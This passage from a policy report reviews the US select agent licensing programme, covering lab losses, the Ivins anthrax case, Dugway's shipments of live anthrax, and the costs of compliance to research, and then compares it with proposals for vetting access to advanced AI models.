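Inspectors may arrive unannounced. If they find serious problems, a laboratory can agree to a supervised plan to correct them or face suspension. No laboratory lost its registration in 2024, but in 2007 the CDC suspended all select agent research at Texas A&M University after learning that the university had failed to report a worker's infection the year before. The university later paid a $1 million penalty. The CDC acted only after an outside watchdog had obtained the university's records, which shows how heavily the programme relies on laboratories to report their own mistakes.

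### Losses and releases

Laboratories reported no thefts and nine losses in 2024. One laboratory found its missing material, and the programme attributed the other eight losses to poor records, such as not noting that someone had used or destroyed a sample. These reports could miss a theft, because a thief could take a small part of a sample and regrow the pathogen, leaving the number of vials unchanged. A thief can similarly copy model weights without removing the originals.

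Laboratories also reported 273 releases, a term that covers accidents such as a spill or a needlestick as well as escapes from the laboratory. None caused an illness. Afterwards, 945 people received medical monitoring or treatment, 876 of them because of the 190 releases at unregistered laboratories. Many of these laboratories encounter a select agent only when it arrives in a sample from a patient or animal, and they may begin testing the sample before they know what it contains. Unless they register, they can keep most agents for only seven days after identifying them. A licence can't prevent these exposures, because the pathogens also exist in nature.

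The programme says that since 2003 work in registered laboratories has caused no deaths among workers and no known illness among the public. This is a good safety record, but the figures depend on reporting and are little guide to how many deliberate attacks the licence has prevented.

### The scientist with authorised access

In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland, had sent the 2001 anthrax letters. He died by suicide that July, before prosecutors could charge him, so the case never went to trial. The evidence included his unusual night-time hours in the laboratory and genetic tests linking the anthrax in the letters to a flask he controlled.

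A 2011 National Academies review found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with an origin in the flask, but the link was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The review did not consider whether Ivins was guilty. Prosecutors had said that more than 100 people had access to the flask, so even a certain match would not have identified the sender.

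If the FBI was right, registration could not have kept Ivins from the anthrax, because his job gave him lawful access. A records check might not have excluded him either, since he continued to work with anthrax for several years after FBI clearance became compulsory in 2003.

In 2011, a panel of psychiatrists and other specialists reviewed his medical records and concluded that his psychiatric history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. The next year, the government introduced broader personal checks for people with access to "Tier 1" agents, those with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse. The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012) describes employers' new duty to assess staff before giving them access and to monitor them afterwards. Employers' procedures must include ways for staff to report concerns about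 themselves and their colleagues.

These checks can reveal a change in behaviour that a criminal record would not show. They also require an employer to judge character, which is much less certain than checking for a conviction. A scientist who fears losing access may avoid seeking help for depression, which could make both the scientist and the laboratory less safe.

### Live anthrax labelled as dead

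The Army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah supplied other laboratories with anthrax for uses such as developing detection equipment. Its staff believed they had killed the anthrax before shipping it, but in May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found that one sample was still alive. Dugway had been sending out live anthrax by mistake for about 12 years. The Pentagon eventually counted 194 laboratories, in all 50 states and nine foreign countries, that had received suspect material directly or from another recipient. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

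The Pentagon's review found that Dugway's treatment did not reliably kill the spores and that its follow-up tests were too weak to detect the survivors. Of 33 batches in Dugway's stocks, 17 contained live anthrax. The review also blamed a lack of agreed scientific standards for killing spores and checking the result. A later Army investigation criticised Dugway's managers and staff.

Dead anthrax was exempt from the select agent rules, so the shipments did not need the programme's approval, and the recipients did not need to be registered or cleared. Once Dugway had wrongly classified a batch as dead, none of these controls applied to it. Vetting the senders more thoroughly would not have prevented the shipments, since nobody at Dugway is known to have meant any harm. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found at least 21 incidents between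 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories had failed to fully inactivate pathogens before shipping them.

The agencies tightened the exemption in 2017. In general, a laboratory must now use a procedure it has shown to work, and then test that nothing has survived. It must also review the procedure every year and investigate any failure.

Anthropic relied on a similar distinction when it released Fable 5 to the public but restricted Mythos 5. In both cases, whether unvetted people can safely have the milder version depends on how well it has been tested.

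### What licensing costs research

Researchers complained of delays from the start. The FBI could not finish its first round of checks before the rules took full effect in November 2003, so the agencies issued provisional approvals to applicants who had submitted their information on time, according to the Federal Register's *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002* (2005). This let existing work continue but gave people access before the government had finished vetting them.

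New laboratories can still wait for years. The agencies considered 15 applications in 2024, 12 of them from earlier years. They approved seven, including one from 2019, while two applicants withdrew and six were still waiting at the end of the year. The annual report does not give reasons for the delays, and some applicants may have been slow to finish their buildings or paperwork. Inspection reports usually arrive faster. In 2025, the Federal Select Agent Program sent 88% of its 164 final reports within its target of 30 business days.

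The evidence on abandoned work is less clear. In October 2001, after consulting the FBI, Iowa State University destroyed an anthrax collection that scientists had built up over seven decades. Researchers lost strains they could not replace. The destruction predated the 2002 Act, so fear and the cost of guarding the collection explain it better than the licence does. A 2010 executive order reproduced by CustomsMobile acknowledged concerns that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate research, and attributed part of the problem to poor coordination among federal agencies.

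A 2010 Carnegie Mellon University study tried to measure the effect of the access rules on research by counting scientific papers on anthrax and Ebola. It found more papers, more authors and more collaboration between institutions after 2002. But the results implied that each paper took two to five times as much American funding as before.

That is the best evidence that licensing greatly harmed research, but licensing probably explains only part of the increase. Government spending on biodefence rose sharply after the letters, and much of the money went into new laboratories and equipment that would take years to lead to papers. Some of the newly funded scientists were also new to the field. The growth in total research is also weak evidence that licensing did no harm, because the same money might have paid for more research without licensing.

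Work has also become more concentrated. The number of registered laboratories fell 21%, from 291 in 2015 to 230 in 2024, and approved transfers fell by half, from 463 to 231. If compliance costs were driving out poorer institutions, one might expect universities to leave faster than government laboratories, but the mix of laboratory types barely changed. The three laboratories that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, though they may have decided this because the work had become too expensive.

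Having fewer laboratories also improves security, because there are fewer places to guard and inspect. The loss to science depends on whether the remaining laboratories can do the work that others gave up, which the programme's figures do not show.

### How the AI arrangements compare

The Select Agent Program is based on a statute, so its requirements bind even unwilling laboratories. The White House's review of frontier models is voluntary, and the developers' verified-user programmes rely on private contracts. The Commerce Department did invoke a statute against Anthropic in June, but Congress had written that statute to control exports.

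The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) notes that the statute is the only overarching federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, and that it covers only listed agents. A newly discovered dangerous pathogen may therefore fall outside it until the agencies update the list.

A published list is still much easier to follow than the classified threshold for frontier models or the unpublished criteria for trusted partners. But a list of named AI models would go out of date quickly. If a developer releases a new model every 49 days, it will release about 15 between biennial reviews. An AI licence would instead need to define the capabilities it covers, which would be harder to check than the name of a bacterium.

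Some AI programmes vet individuals too, but Anthropic relies on employers to do the background checks for its middle tier of cyber access. The Select Agent Program combines the employer's judgement with a search of government records that a private developer could not do alone. An American AI licence could combine the two in the same way, without the government making every decision about who needs access.

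The right of appeal is useful even though all four appeals failed in 2024. An applicant can ask the government to correct a mistaken identity or an outdated record, which is more than either developer's help page offers someone who has been refused. But the appeal covers only the government's decisions, not an employer's view that a scientist is unsuitable to work with a Tier 1 agent, which is the most subjective judgement in the process.

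The GAO reported in 2017 that the programme was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it oversaw, because the health and agriculture departments run registered laboratories themselves. The NSA has a similar conflict of interest when it helps decide which AI models need review, because it also uses such models.

Inspection would be the hardest feature to copy. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of users to need advanced cyber capabilities. If 300,000 people needed clearance every three years, the government would have to process 100,000 a year, about 24 times as many as the Select Agent Program approved in 2024. The FBI could probably manage the records checks, since the division that does them already handles more than 20 million background checks a year for gun sales and permits. But the programme carries out nearly one inspection a year for every registered laboratory,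 and no government has enough inspectors to do that for every company that wants to test its own network. If developers host the model themselves, they could replace some inspections by monitoring how customers use it, which would again leave much of the supervision to the companies that sell it.
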